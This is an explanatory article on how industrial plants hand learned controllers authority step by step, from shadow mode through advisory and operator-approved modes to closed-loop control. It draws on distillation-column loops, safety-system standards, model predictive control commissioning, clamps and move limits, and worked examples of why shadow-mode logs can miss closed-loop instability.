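# Granting learned controllers authority over industrial plants step by step, from shadow mode to closed-loop control

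## How a plant is controlled, and what it means to give a controller authority

Refineries, chemical works, gas plants and power stations run around the clock, mostly under automatic control. Controllers hold temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels close to target values, while a few operators in a control room watch the screens and step in when something drifts. Some plants have begun to add a *learned controller* on top of these, whose decisions come from a model or policy fitted to data, such as a neural network. It may reduce energy use or make the product steadier, but engineers cannot predict what it will do in every condition, and a bad move can spoil product, damage equipment or hurt people. Plants therefore tend to give it authority in steps. It first runs on live data without affecting the plant, then advises the operators, then proposes changes for an operator to accept,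 and only then makes changes itself, within narrow limits.

What that authority amounts to depends on what already controls the plant.

### Five loops on a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the reboiler, a boiler at the foot of the column. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down over them, so the light component collects at the top and the heavy one at the bottom. A condenser turns the top vapour back into liquid, which falls into a drum. Part of that liquid leaves as the distillate, or top product, and the rest returns to the column as *reflux*.

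In *Lecture 25b* of a university course on separations, Courtemanche describes five control loops for such a column. Each loop pairs a measurement with something it can adjust.

| The loop measures | The loop moves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Column pressure | Cooling-water valve on the condenser | Condense vapour as fast as the reboiler makes it |
| Temperature on a chosen tray | Distillate valve | Hold the purity of the top product |
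| Level in the distillate drum | Reflux flow | Keep the drum from emptying or overflowing |
| Steam flow to the reboiler | Steam valve | Fix the rate of boiling |
| Liquid level in the column base | Flow of bottom product | Keep the base from emptying or flooding |

Purity is not in the left-hand column. The loop infers it from the temperature on a tray where temperature responds strongly to composition. Two of the loops also work through a second loop, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. For example, the drum-level controller changes the *setpoint* (the target value) of a flow controller, which moves the reflux valve. One controller setting another's target is therefore ordinary practice, and most of the learned controllers that plants have tried do the same thing one level higher.

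The loops disturb one another. More steam makes more vapour, which raises the pressure. The pressure loop then opens the cooling water, which raises the level in the drum, and the level loop responds by increasing the reflux, which changes the tray temperature. A change in the feed disturbs all five loops at once, and Courtemanche warns that stability is a challenge.

Inside nearly every such loop sits the same short calculation, the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe as dominant at this level. It takes the error $e$, the setpoint $r$ minus the measurement $y$, and turns it into an output $u$ such as a valve position:

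$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}, \qquad e(t) = r(t) - y(t)$$

The controller reacts to the present error, adds a correction that grows for as long as the error lasts, and allows for how fast the error is changing. In an invented example for the steam loop, the setpoint is 10 tonnes an hour and the meter reads 9.5, so the error is 0.5. With $K_p = 4$, the controller immediately opens the valve by two percentage points. With $K_i = 2$ per minute, it opens the valve by one more point for every minute the error stays at 0.5. The derivative term damps overshoot, though engineers often leave it out for noisy flow signals. Such a loop repeats this calculation every second or so.

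### From the loops to the control room

The loops run in a *distributed control system* (DCS), a network of industrial computers near the equipment, with screens for the operators in a central room. The simple automatic loops and rules in the DCS make up the plant's base-layer control. They hold setpoints but cannot work out whether 10 tonnes of steam an hour is a good setpoint.

The operators answer that question, or a *supervisory controller* does by choosing setpoints for the base layer below it. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy as layers with different goals and time scales. It places model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan several moves ahead, in the supervisory layer and economic optimisation of the whole plant above it. On the column, the base layer corrects the steam valve from second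 to second, while the supervisory layer may check every few minutes whether slightly less steam would still give pure enough product.

Operators can intervene by typing a new setpoint and leaving the loop in automatic, or by putting the loop in manual and setting the valve position themselves. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the DCS raises an alarm and someone has to respond.

"Closed loop" has two meanings here. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), lists three ways to configure a control system: open loop, where established settings determine the output; closed loop, where the output affects the input so as to maintain the objective; and manual, where people control everything. By that definition, the steam loop has been closed all along. When plant engineers speak of a learned controller "going closed-loop", they mean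 an outer loop, in which the learned controller writes the setpoint and reads back the effect of its change.

### The safety system stands apart

If the cooling water fails and the column pressure climbs beyond what the pressure loop can correct, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves, called the *safety instrumented system*, shuts off the steam, whatever the controllers are doing. The International Electrotechnical Commission set the rules for these systems in the process industries in the first edition of its standard 61511 (IEC, 2003). *Functional safety* (IEC, 2017), a consolidated edition, has since replaced it.

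The 2003 text groups ordinary control, alarms and operator supervision into one layer of protection, surrounded by safety systems and mechanical devices such as relief valves, with emergency response outside those. If a plant's control system is not built to the safety standard, the plant may claim that the system cuts a risk by a factor of less than 10, and may not assume a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years. By contrast, the lowest grade of safety function must cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and higher grades by up to 100,000. The later wording, which the safety consultancy Kenexis explains in its podcast, keeps the limit of 10 for ordinary control.

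The standard also requires any control system not built to it to be separate from and independent of the safety system, to the extent that the safety system's integrity is not compromised. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a long-standing member of the American committee on the standard, reads "to the extent" as an immediate retreat from full separation. The two systems may exchange data, and they may share a sensor or valve if the plant can demonstrate that a control failure will not disable the safety function.

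The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry body, gives five reasons for keeping the control and safety systems apart: fewer failures that affect both at once, freedom to change the control system, easier validation of the safety system, better security, and less analysis to prove that everything works. It describes designs ranging from an air gap between the two systems to a single logic unit that runs both. By 2017, designs with a shared network were becoming common, while single-unit designs were still few.

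According to the guidance, engineers alter control systems far more often than safety systems. A learned controller that retrains on fresh data changes even more often, so learned controllers belong on the control side, where engineers are freer to make changes. When a plant chooses a programmable logic unit for a safety function of the second-lowest grade based on the unit's past record, the 2003 text requires the assessment to show that the unit uses no artificial intelligence.

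One might ask why, with such a system in place, anybody should worry about what the learned controller does. Part of the answer is that the safety system guards against a short list of hazards and has no bearing on off-specification product or wasted steam. The rest is arithmetic. For a function that acts only on demand,

$$\text{accidents per year} \approx \text{demands per year} \times \text{probability that the function fails when needed}.$$

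If the safety function fails once in 100 demands and the column needs it once in ten years, the accident happens about once in 1,000 years. A new controller that pushes the column to its trip point once a year raises the accident rate to about once in 100 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

### What makes a controller "learned"

A *neural process model* is a neural network, fitted to plant records, that predicts the plant's next state from its present temperatures, levels and flows and a proposed set of moves. A separate optimiser, often model predictive control, uses these predictions to compare candidate moves and picks the best that respects the limits.

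A *reinforcement-learning policy* is a function, usually also a neural network, that takes the plant's state and returns the move without that search. A training algorithm adjusts it by trial, on a simulator, on past records or on the plant, to lower a running penalty such as steam used plus deviation from target.

The two kinds of controller handle limits differently. An optimiser can include "tray temperature below 95 degrees" as an explicit constraint on its search. Reinforcement learning has no equally settled way to do this. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, rate its handling of constraints as immature, especially for constraints on the state of the process. Bloor and colleagues add that a common formulation satisfies constraints only on average, which is typically not enough for engineering. A column that stays below its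 temperature limit on average can still exceed it every afternoon. With both kinds of controller, a model learned from data may not hold far outside the conditions in that data.

### Four levels of authority

In Bloor and colleagues' notation, the next state of the column is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current state, $u_t$ is the setpoints in force and $d_t$ is disturbances such as a change in the feed. The level of authority determines how much of $u_t$ comes from the learned controller. The *incumbent* is whatever ran the process before, whether operators, rules or a conventional controller.

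| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Whose moves shape the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The incumbent | The incumbent | The incumbent's only |
| Advisory mode | The operator, who sees a recommendation | The operator, by hand | The operator's, including any advice they followed |
| Operator-approved mode | The operator, who accepts or rejects | The system, after acceptance | The accepted proposals, plus the operator's own moves |
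| Closed-loop authority | The learned controller, within limits | The learned controller | The learned controller's own |

Suppose the steam setpoint is 10.0 tonnes an hour and the learned controller's output is 9.8. In shadow mode, the 9.8 goes into a log that nobody in the control room sees. The steam stays at 10.0, and the next tray temperature results from that flow. The log therefore records how the learned controller responds to conditions that its own outputs did not help produce.

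In advisory mode, the 9.8 appears on a screen. The operator may enter it immediately or ten minutes later, enter 9.9 instead, or ignore it. The share of recommendations that operators carry out, fully or in part, is called *compliance*, and the column's behavior depends on compliance as much as on the advice.

In operator-approved mode, the operator clicks, and the system writes 9.8 to the DCS. A person still judges each move, but the typing and much of the delay disappear, and the software link from the learned controller to the DCS now carries real commands.

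With closed-loop authority, the controller writes 9.8 and its next input reflects 9.8, so its mistakes can compound. If it tends to cut steam a little too far, the trays cool, the next decision starts from a cooler column, and after a few rounds the column may be in a state that rarely occurs in the training data. In shadow mode, the same tendency would only have made the logged values slightly low.

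Plants do not always use all four. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, describes how a Japanese chemical company went from a simulator to six months in which operators manually entered the advice they accepted, and then to direct control.

A controller's authority has a scope as well as a level. A plant can widen the scope by variable, giving the controller the steam setpoint first and the tray-temperature setpoint later, or by plant section, with one column under the new controller and its neighbours under the old one. It can also restrict the controller to a set of operating conditions, called the *operating envelope*, such as steady running at 80 to 100 percent of design feed and never start-up. Finally, it can restrict direct control to certain hours, such as weekday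 shifts when the engineers who built the controller are in the building. The term "closed-loop AI control" means little unless all four limits are known. At ENEOS it meant control of two valves on one tower. Within the controller's scope, clamps fix the highest and lowest values it may write, and move limits cap the size of each change. A watchdog timer withdraws its authority if its signal stops, and bumpless transfer keeps the valves from jumping when control changes hands.

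### Why plants go in steps

Trial and error on a live plant is slow and expensive. A column can take an hour or more to settle after a change, so an algorithm that needed 10,000 separate trials, a modest number for reinforcement learning, would take more than a year at one trial an hour and make bad product for much of that time. Lawrence and colleagues write that a physical system cannot be extensively probed. Their 2024 survey found few tests of reinforcement learning on real equipment, and most of those involved tuning PID loops or small problems, most commonly laboratory water tanks. Past records are a cheaper source of data, but operators keep a plant near its usual state, so the records contain little about other states.

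Training on a simulator avoids the cost of experimenting on the real plant but introduces a different error. Lawrence and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal on a simulator is optimal on the plant only if the two are identical. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty *within* a model, such as a feed whose composition varies, from doubt about whether the model has the right structure. Engineers can train a policy to handle the first kind by varying the simulated feed, but this won't reveal the slow fouling of the reboiler's tubes if the simulator leaves it out. Plants also change after the simulator is finished. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, lists process models that drift over time among the significant risks of AI in plant control.

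Operators must also be able to take back control of the plant. NIST recommends that a control system degrade gracefully, from full automation to an emergency state with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. That only works if the base-layer loops are still in service under the learned controller, and if operators know what it has been doing and can still run the column without it. Months of advisory running give them time to learn how the controller behaves while they still run the column themselves every day. At ENEOS, according to Control Global, operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation at any point after it took direct control, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout.

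## Model predictive control: how refineries bring a new controller online

Oil refineries had to work out how to hand a plant to a new controller decades before reinforcement learning was used in one. The controller was *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses a model of the process to forecast how temperatures, flows and product qualities would respond to different moves, then makes the move with the best forecast. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973. By 1999 the surveyed vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, and refining made up 67 percent of those they assigned to an industry. The totals are rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application. Undated slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers put the worldwide number in the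 tens of thousands. Darby and Nikolaou (2012), in *MPC*, still described linear MPC as "the technology of choice" for processes with many interacting variables and limits.

Most of these systems are learned controllers in the limited sense that engineers fit the model to plant data. The model is usually linear, so doubling a control move doubles the predicted response, though a few vendors sold neural-network versions.

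### How the controller picks a move

For example, a fired heater burns gas to heat crude oil on its way to a distillation column. A base-layer loop adjusts the fuel to hold the oil's outlet temperature at a setpoint. The MPC system supplies that setpoint to hold a temperature inside the column at its target.

Engineers first need to know what the column does when the heater setpoint changes. In this invented plant, raising the setpoint by 1 °C and leaving it there warms the column by 0.3 °C after 10 minutes, by 0.8 °C after 30, and by 1.2 °C once everything has settled. Engineers call such a list of numbers a step-response model. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter of their textbook on process control, write it as

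$$\hat y_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} S_i\,\Delta u_{t-i+1} + S_N\,u_{t-N+1}$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast, $\Delta u$ is a change in the heater setpoint, and $S_i$ is the response $i$ steps after a change of one unit. The forecast adds up the effects of all past moves, each at its own stage of working through the plant, and the last term collects everything older than $N$ steps. The model is never exact, so at every step the software takes the gap between the latest reading and the model's figure for that moment, and adds the gap to all its forecasts.

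The simplest control law uses the prediction for one future moment. Suppose the column will be 2 °C too cold in 30 minutes if the heater setpoint stays where it is. Raising the setpoint by 1 °C warms the column by 0.8 °C in that time, so the controller raises it by 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 °C. Moves are smaller when the controller has longer to close the gap. Closing the same gap in 10 minutes would take a move of 2 / 0.3, or nearly 7 °C.

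Commercial systems consider many future moments and many variables at once. For a single input and output, a typical version of the problem they solve is

$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{P} q\,(r-\hat y_{t+j})^2 + \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} s\,(\Delta u_{t+j})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\min}\le u_{t+j}\le u_{\max},\;\; |\Delta u_{t+j}|\le \Delta u_{\max}$$

The first sum penalises forecast errors over the next $P$ steps, and the second penalises the $M$ planned moves. The conditions on the right are the clamp and the move limit. The software sends only the first planned move to the plant. It then takes new measurements and solves the problem again, typically every 30 seconds to two minutes, according to *MPC*, a conference paper by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou with the same title as the 2012 review.

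The controller writes the heater setpoint itself and can always keep it within its limits, but cold feed may push the column temperature past its limit whatever the heater does. Most products therefore treat limits on outputs such as column temperature as soft, so the optimiser may cross them at a penalty that grows with the size of the violation.

The profit comes from running close to such limits. An early refinery application earned a reported $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a column's lighter product. According to Qin and Badgwell's summary, its engineers argued that steadier control brings little benefit by itself and is profitable when it lets the plant move a setpoint closer to a limit without crossing it. A controller confined to a narrow band in the middle of the range will therefore recover only part of its cost, so the plant has a continuing reason to widen the band.

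### From step tests to a closed loop

An MPC project begins by disturbing the plant on purpose. In a *pretest*, engineers check the instruments, repair sticking valves and retune the base-layer loops that will receive the controller's setpoints. They also give each input one small step, to learn roughly how far and how fast each output responds. That tells them how large the steps in the main test can be:

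$$\Delta u_{\max} = \frac{\Delta y_{\max}}{K}$$

Here $\Delta y_{\max}$ is the largest change the plant can tolerate in an output, and $K$ is the settled change in that output per unit of input. If the column can tolerate a 6 °C change, and each degree at the heater eventually changes the column temperature by 1.2 °C, the heater steps can be up to 5 °C. Normal fluctuations would hide the effect of a much smaller step, and a larger one could spoil product or push the plant into a region where a linear model no longer fits. Seborg and colleagues caution that the formula covers only the settled state, so an output may still cross its limit before it settles.

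In the main test, engineers move each input 8 to 15 times. The test runs day and night and can last 5 to 15 days, and operators may step in to avoid a critical situation. Some vendors recommend a total time of six times the longest settling time, multiplied by the combined number of inputs and measured disturbances. With ten inputs, two measured disturbances and a settling time of three hours, that is 216 hours, or nine days. Darby and colleagues report that testing and fitting the model often take more than half of the project. Engineers may make the moves by hand or leave them to software. In the closed-loop tests that have become more common since the early 2000s, a controller with a preliminary model helps choose the moves, so it already has some authority before commissioning begins.

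Engineers then simulate the controller against the fitted model, and repeat the simulations with deliberate errors in the model to see how much error the controller tolerates. Qin and Badgwell write that these simulations cannot cover every combination of limits that might be active at once.

Seborg and colleagues describe three steps for bringing a new controller online in the live plant. The controller first runs in "prediction mode", a form of shadow mode in which engineers compare its forecasts with measurements. Once the forecasts are satisfactory, the engineers check whether its calculated moves look reasonable. Finally, they let it write setpoints to the distributed control system (DCS).

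A poor model can pass the forecast check if engineers do it carelessly. The software corrects its forecasts to the latest reading at every step, and a column temperature hardly changes in a minute, so even a poor model forecasts the next minute well. Forecasts made 15 or 30 steps ahead are a much harder test, and one of the textbook's worked examples compares the plant's response with predictions made 15 steps earlier. The existing controls also need to move the heater during the trial, because any model can correctly forecast a steady temperature when nothing changes.

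Published procedures give little detail on closing the loop. Qin and Badgwell summarize vendor practice as "Close the loop and refine the tuning as needed." Engineers usually begin with a few variables, set the limits close to the present values, keep the moves slow, and widen the limits as they and the operators gain confidence. Where skilled staff are scarce, Darby and colleagues similarly recommend starting with several small controllers and merging them into one large controller later. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, add that a plant can switch off one small controller and leave the others running, and can more easily find the faulty part of a small model.

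According to Darby and colleagues, commissioning typically takes two to three weeks, and 50 to 70 percent of the effort goes into the models. At worst, engineers find that the model or the base-layer control is inadequate and have to repeat part of the plant test.

This sequence has no stage like the six months at ENEOS when operators entered recommendations by hand. The plant test partly makes up for this, because operators watch the process respond to perhaps a hundred deliberate step changes. But it doesn't show them how the controller combines moves, each of which depends on every output at once. Forbes and colleagues describe some operators who switch the controller off whenever they don't understand a move, sometimes for the rest of the shift, and others who leave everything to it and blame it for every problem. The researchers recommend showing operators the forecasts and marking which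 limits are active.

The case for the sequence rests on long use. Qin and Badgwell took their outline from vendors' product literature, and Darby and colleagues write from their own experience. Neither paper compares plants that followed every step with plants that skipped one. Darby and colleagues also find that some companies consistently make MPC work and others do not. The words "satisfactory" and "reasonable" have no numerical definitions. Qin and Badgwell list among the technology's weaknesses the lack of any method for deciding when a model is good enough.

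### Clamps, move limits, move suppression and envelopes

| Limiter | What engineers set | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Highest and lowest value of one setpoint | How far the setpoint can go | How fast it gets there |
| Move limit | Largest change per step or per minute | How fast the setpoint moves | How far it goes, given time |
| Move suppression | A penalty on moves inside the optimiser | How readily the controller moves | The size of a move when the error is large |
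| Operating envelope | Plant conditions in which the controller may act | When it acts | What it does inside those conditions |

The difference between a move limit and move suppression matters most when something goes wrong. With one move and one forecast, the optimiser minimises $(e-K\Delta u)^2 + s\,(\Delta u)^2$, where $e$ is the forecast error, and the answer is

$$\Delta u = \frac{K e}{K^2+s}$$

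With $K=1$ and no penalty, an error of 4 °C produces a move of 4 °C. With $s=3$, the move shrinks to 1 °C. But if a failed sensor produces an error of 40 °C, the same penalty allows a move of 10 °C. Move suppression makes the controller's moves smaller but does not cap their size, so it cannot replace a hard limit.

Penalizing control moves more heavily also worsens performance. Seborg and colleagues simulated a distillation column and raised the penalty from 0.1 to 10. The reflux and steam moved more smoothly, but the accumulated error in the bottom product's composition rose from 34.5 to 54.6, and in the top product's from 11.9 to 28.9. Choosing the penalty takes trial and error. In Forbes and colleagues' example with one input and one output, plausible values ranged from 10 to 1,000.

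MPC products differ in how they enforce hard limits. Qin and Badgwell describe one that calculates its moves without limits and then clips any that go too far, and another that fixes any input that exceeds its limit at that limit and recalculates the rest. Both keep the inputs in bounds, but the resulting loss of performance is hard to predict. A limit that exists only inside the optimiser is only as reliable as the optimiser's software, so it is prudent to program the same clamp and move limit into the DCS.

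The range of the plant tests sets the envelope, because the fitted model is unreliable outside that range. One neural-network product in Qin and Badgwell's survey calculates a confidence index as it runs. When the index is poor, the product gradually turns off the neural part and falls back on a linear model. A simpler method divides the plant's conditions into regions and gives each its own model. Forbes and colleagues describe paper machines that switch models and tuning when production moves from one group of paper weights to another.

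Equipment faults also affect when a controller should have authority. Two of the products switch themselves off at once if a critical measurement fails, but most do not detect a sensor that drifts while its readings remain plausible. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), a trade-press article, warns that the technology is not designed for abnormal situations. Start-ups and pump failures therefore belong outside the controller's operating envelope, however well it performs in steady operation.

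### A heater held to five degrees

Suppose the operator has set the heater outlet to 360 °C. The controller may choose any setpoint from 355 to 365 °C and change it by at most 0.5 °C a minute. An alarm sounds when the controller's setpoint is 3 °C away from the operator's. Then a sensor in the column fails and reads far too cold, so the controller keeps trying to raise the setpoint.

The setpoint climbs by 0.5 °C a minute. The alarm sounds after 6 minutes, when the setpoint has risen 3 °C, and the setpoint reaches the clamp after 10 minutes, when it has risen 5 °C. The operator therefore has four minutes after the alarm to step in before the setpoint reaches the clamp. If nobody does, the setpoint stays at 365 °C.

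How soon the alarm sounds depends on which variable it monitors, because the oil temperature lags behind its setpoint. If the lag has a time constant of 8 minutes, the measured outlet temperature has risen only about 2 °C when the setpoint reaches the clamp. An alarm on the measured temperature, also set at 3 °C, would sound after about 13 minutes, three minutes after the setpoint reached its maximum.

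The clamp also needs a fixed centre. If the software allowed 5 °C either side of the *current* setpoint, the band would move with the controller and the heater could climb 30 °C in an hour. Centring the band on the operator's value prevents that, but the band still moves if the operator keeps changing that value to match the controller's setpoints.

The next table gives the same fault under looser limits. The last column assumes that the operator acts five minutes after the alarm.

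| Clamp | Move limit | Alarm sounds after | Setpoint reaches clamp after | Setpoint offset when the operator acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 °C | 0.5 °C/min | 6 min | 10 min | 5 °C |
| ±10 °C | 0.5 °C/min | 6 min | 20 min | 5.5 °C |
| ±5 °C | 1 °C/min | 3 min | 5 min | 5 °C |
| ±10 °C | 1 °C/min | 3 min | 10 min | 8 °C |

If the operator responds on time, doubling only the clamp adds 0.5 °C, and doubling both the clamp and the speed adds 3 °C. If nobody responds, the wider clamp allows 10 °C at either speed.

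### What limits fail to do

Clamps limit each variable separately, so they may still allow a harmful combination of moves. For example, a heater's tubes get hotter when the oil leaves at a higher temperature or when less oil flows through them. Suppose each extra degree at the outlet adds 2 °C to the tube metal, each 1 percent cut in flow adds 1.5 °C, and the tubes can tolerate a rise of 15 °C. The clamps let the controller raise the outlet temperature by 5 °C and cut the flow by 5 percent. Either move alone is safe, adding 10 °C or 7.5 °C, but together they add 17.5 °C, which is more than the tubes can tolerate.

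Engineers can handle this pair by making the tube temperature an output with its own limit, if the plant measures it or can model it. They cannot check every combination that way, because typical applications have up to 20 inputs, and 20 inputs with a high and a low clamp each have $2^{20}$ extreme combinations, more than a million.

A limit on one variable also changes what the controller does with the others. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine with two dryer sections, whose steam pressures control moisture at two points. After a disturbance, the second section's steam pressure reached its maximum. Two separate loops would have brought the first moisture back to target and left the second off target. The MPC system let the first drift below target to bring the second closer. This was correct here, though it can look like an overreaction to an operator used to separate loops.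 Darby and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the most effective inputs are at their limits and the controller has to make large moves with weaker ones, which can cause cycling or instability.

Move limits delay the controller's corrections. Suppose the calculated setpoint swings 4 °C above and below 360 °C every 20 minutes in response to a feed disturbance. At its steepest, it changes by $2\pi \times 4 / 20$, or about 1.3 °C a minute. If the move limit is 0.5 °C a minute, the actual setpoint rises for ten minutes and falls for ten, reaches only 2.5 °C either side of 360 °C, and reverses almost three minutes after the calculated one. Late corrections can push the column past its target just as it was recovering, and then the next correction comes late too. Whether the cycle dies out depends on the heater and the tuning.

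The delay grows with the size of the swing, and a swing of 1.5 °C would pass through this limiter unchanged, so a quiet trial may never reveal the problem. The problem is worse if the limiter sits in the DCS and the optimiser does not account for it, because the forecasts then include moves that never reached the heater. Feeding the actual setpoint back into the model removes that error, but the delay remains. An oscillation during a trial does not prove that the move limit is the cause. McMillan and Weiner (2013) point out in *Model Predictive Control* that coarse resolution in an instrument or valve can also produce a steady cycle.

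Finally, tight limits make good and bad controllers look alike. In the simulated column, Seborg and colleagues let the reflux and the steam each move only 0.15 pounds a minute either way. They compared an MPC controller that planned with the limits against one that ignored them and ran into them. The accumulated errors were nearly the same, 36.8 and 34.5 for the bottom product and 11.5 and 11.9 for the top. Both controllers had at least one input at its limit much of the time, so the limits largely determined the outcome. Seborg and colleagues expect a clearer difference on larger problems, where more inputs remain free.

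At the heater, a controller that calculates 366 °C and one that calculates 440 °C both write 365 °C. Engineers can tell them apart only if the log keeps the calculated value as well as the written one. Even then, the log does not show what the second controller would have done next if the oil had actually been at 440 °C. Any shadow-mode record has the same gap.

Darby and colleagues report that operators who distrust a controller sometimes "pinch" an input by setting its upper and lower limits close together. The controller still counts as switched on, so pinching doesn't lower its *service factor*, the share of time it is in use, which plants commonly track. A plant could therefore report a service factor of 95 percent for a controller that has hardly moved its inputs.

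### Each widening is a new step

Months of good running with a heater's setpoint clamped to ±5 °C are evidence only about how the controller performs within that range. If the setpoint spent most of that time at the clamp, they are not strong evidence even about that, because the clamp was determining the setpoint. Seborg and colleagues recommend tracking the share of time each input spends at its limit. A high share is a commercial reason to widen the limits, because the optimiser keeps finding value beyond them, but it also means that the controller's own behavior has had little testing on the plant.

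Widening the clamp to ±10 °C takes the heater beyond the 5 °C steps of the plant test, so the model is extrapolating there. The engineers first need to run another set of steps and compare forecasts made well ahead with what the column does. They also have to rework the fault calculation. At 1 °C a minute and ±10 °C, the alarm that gave adequate warning before may need to sound at 2 °C, or the operator may need to be faster. They have to recheck combinations too, since the extra heat that was harmless at the old flow clamp may overheat the tubes at the new one. Changing one limit at a time makes it easier to trace any trouble to its cause.

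Darby and colleagues note that engineers see only a few combinations of active limits during commissioning, and that some appear only at certain times of year, so engineers must wait for some of the evidence. Warm cooling water in summer, for example, reduces how much vapour a condenser can condense, so a column may reach its pressure limit in July at a heater temperature that caused no trouble in March. A plant that widens the clamp in spring could keep the old clamp as its summer setting until the controller has run through a hot month.

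## What running a controller in shadow mode can and cannot show

Refinery engineers check both the forecasts and the calculated moves of a new MPC system in shadow mode. Shadow running costs little and is very good for finding faults in the data and software around a controller, but it is a poor way to predict how the plant will behave once that controller is in charge.

### Faults that a shadow log exposes

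The examples in this table are invented, but they use the column and heater from before.

| Fault | Example | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | The tray temperature freezes at 91.7 °C for six hours | One input stays flat while the readings around it move |
| Missing or late measurement | The training file lists each laboratory purity result at the time of sampling, but the live result arrives two hours later | Forecasts are worse than they were in development |
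| Slow computation | The optimiser needs 8 seconds on most cycles but 140 when several limits are active, and a cycle lasts 60 | Gaps where a proposal should be |
| Proposal outside a known limit | The controller calculates 372 °C against a clamp of 365 °C | A count of violations, if the log keeps the unclamped value |
| Disagreement with the incumbent | The controller would cut steam while the operator raises it | A list of times for engineers and operators to go through |

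Several of these faults are hard to find without shadow mode. A neural network is as likely to return a plausible number for a frozen input as for a live one, and the late purity result doesn't appear in the historical file.

Disagreements between the controller and the operator take the most work, because someone has to explain each one. The controller may have found a cheaper way to run the column, or the operator may have known about a pump under repair that no sensor reports. Carmakers use a similar method. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) describes a scheme that feeds automated driving software the real sensor data of a car driven by a person, gives the software no access to the steering or brakes, and compares its virtual behavior with the driver's.

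The number of disagreements depends on how large a difference engineers decide to count. A small difference can still matter a great deal.

### Two controllers that differ by at most 0.09

Let $x$ be the deviation of a temperature from its target, in degrees, and $u$ the correction a controller makes at each step. In this plant, a correction takes one extra step to arrive:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t-1)$$

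The incumbent uses $u = -0.3x$ and the learned controller uses $u = -1.2x$. While the incumbent holds $x$ within 0.1 of the target, their outputs differ by at most $(1.2 - 0.3) \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and always push in the same direction. If the engineers count only differences above 0.1, they could run the comparison for a year without finding one.

To see what happens when either controller runs the plant, put $u = -Kx$ into the equation, which gives $x(t+1) = x(t) - K\,x(t-1)$. Solutions of the form $x(t) = z^t$ must satisfy

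$$z^2 - z + K = 0.$$

For any $K$ above 0.25, the two roots are complex with magnitude $\sqrt{K}$, so the temperature oscillates and its swings change by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ at each step. With $K = 0.3$, the factor is 0.55 and the deviation dies out. With $K = 1.2$, the factor is 1.095 and the swings double roughly every 8 steps.

The next table starts both controllers from a deviation of 0.1, with no earlier correction on its way.

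| Step | Deviation under the incumbent | Deviation under the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.040 | −0.140 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.191 |
| 9 | −0.001 | −0.255 |
| 12 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.530 |

The learned controller makes a correction of −0.12 at step 0. At step 1 that correction has not yet taken effect, so the temperature is still 0.1 too high and the controller makes the same correction again. The two corrections together take the temperature from 0.1 above the target to 0.14 below it, and the controller then overcorrects in the other direction. After 50 steps the swings would reach about 10 degrees if nothing stopped them.

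An engineer could plot the logged proposals against the temperature and find that the learned controller reacts four times as strongly as the incumbent. That would be a good reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't show whether the closed loop would be stable, because stability depends on the plant as well as the controller. On a plant without the extra delay, where $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, the learned controller takes a deviation of 0.1 to −0.02 in one step, while the incumbent only brings it down to 0.07. The learned controller is better on that plant, and its proposals still stay within 0.09 of the incumbent's.

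### How a controller's own moves change what it sees

The learned controller in the example made no mistake that anyone could find in the states the incumbent produced. It failed in states that it had produced itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this effect for a controller that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the copy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, each step can cost at most 1, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If the copy went on seeing the expert's states, its mistakes would add about $\varepsilon T$ to the cost. But a mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, where the copy had nothing to learn from. Their bound on the total cost $J$ allows for that:

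$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as 100 rather than 1. Each step costs at most 1, so the bound does not rule out failure at every step, even for a controller that agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the controller never recovers, it incurs a loss at every remaining step. With the same numbers, the average loss over all possible times of the first mistake is about 37 steps out of 100. That is well below the bound, but 37 times the one step expected from the 1 percent error rate alone.

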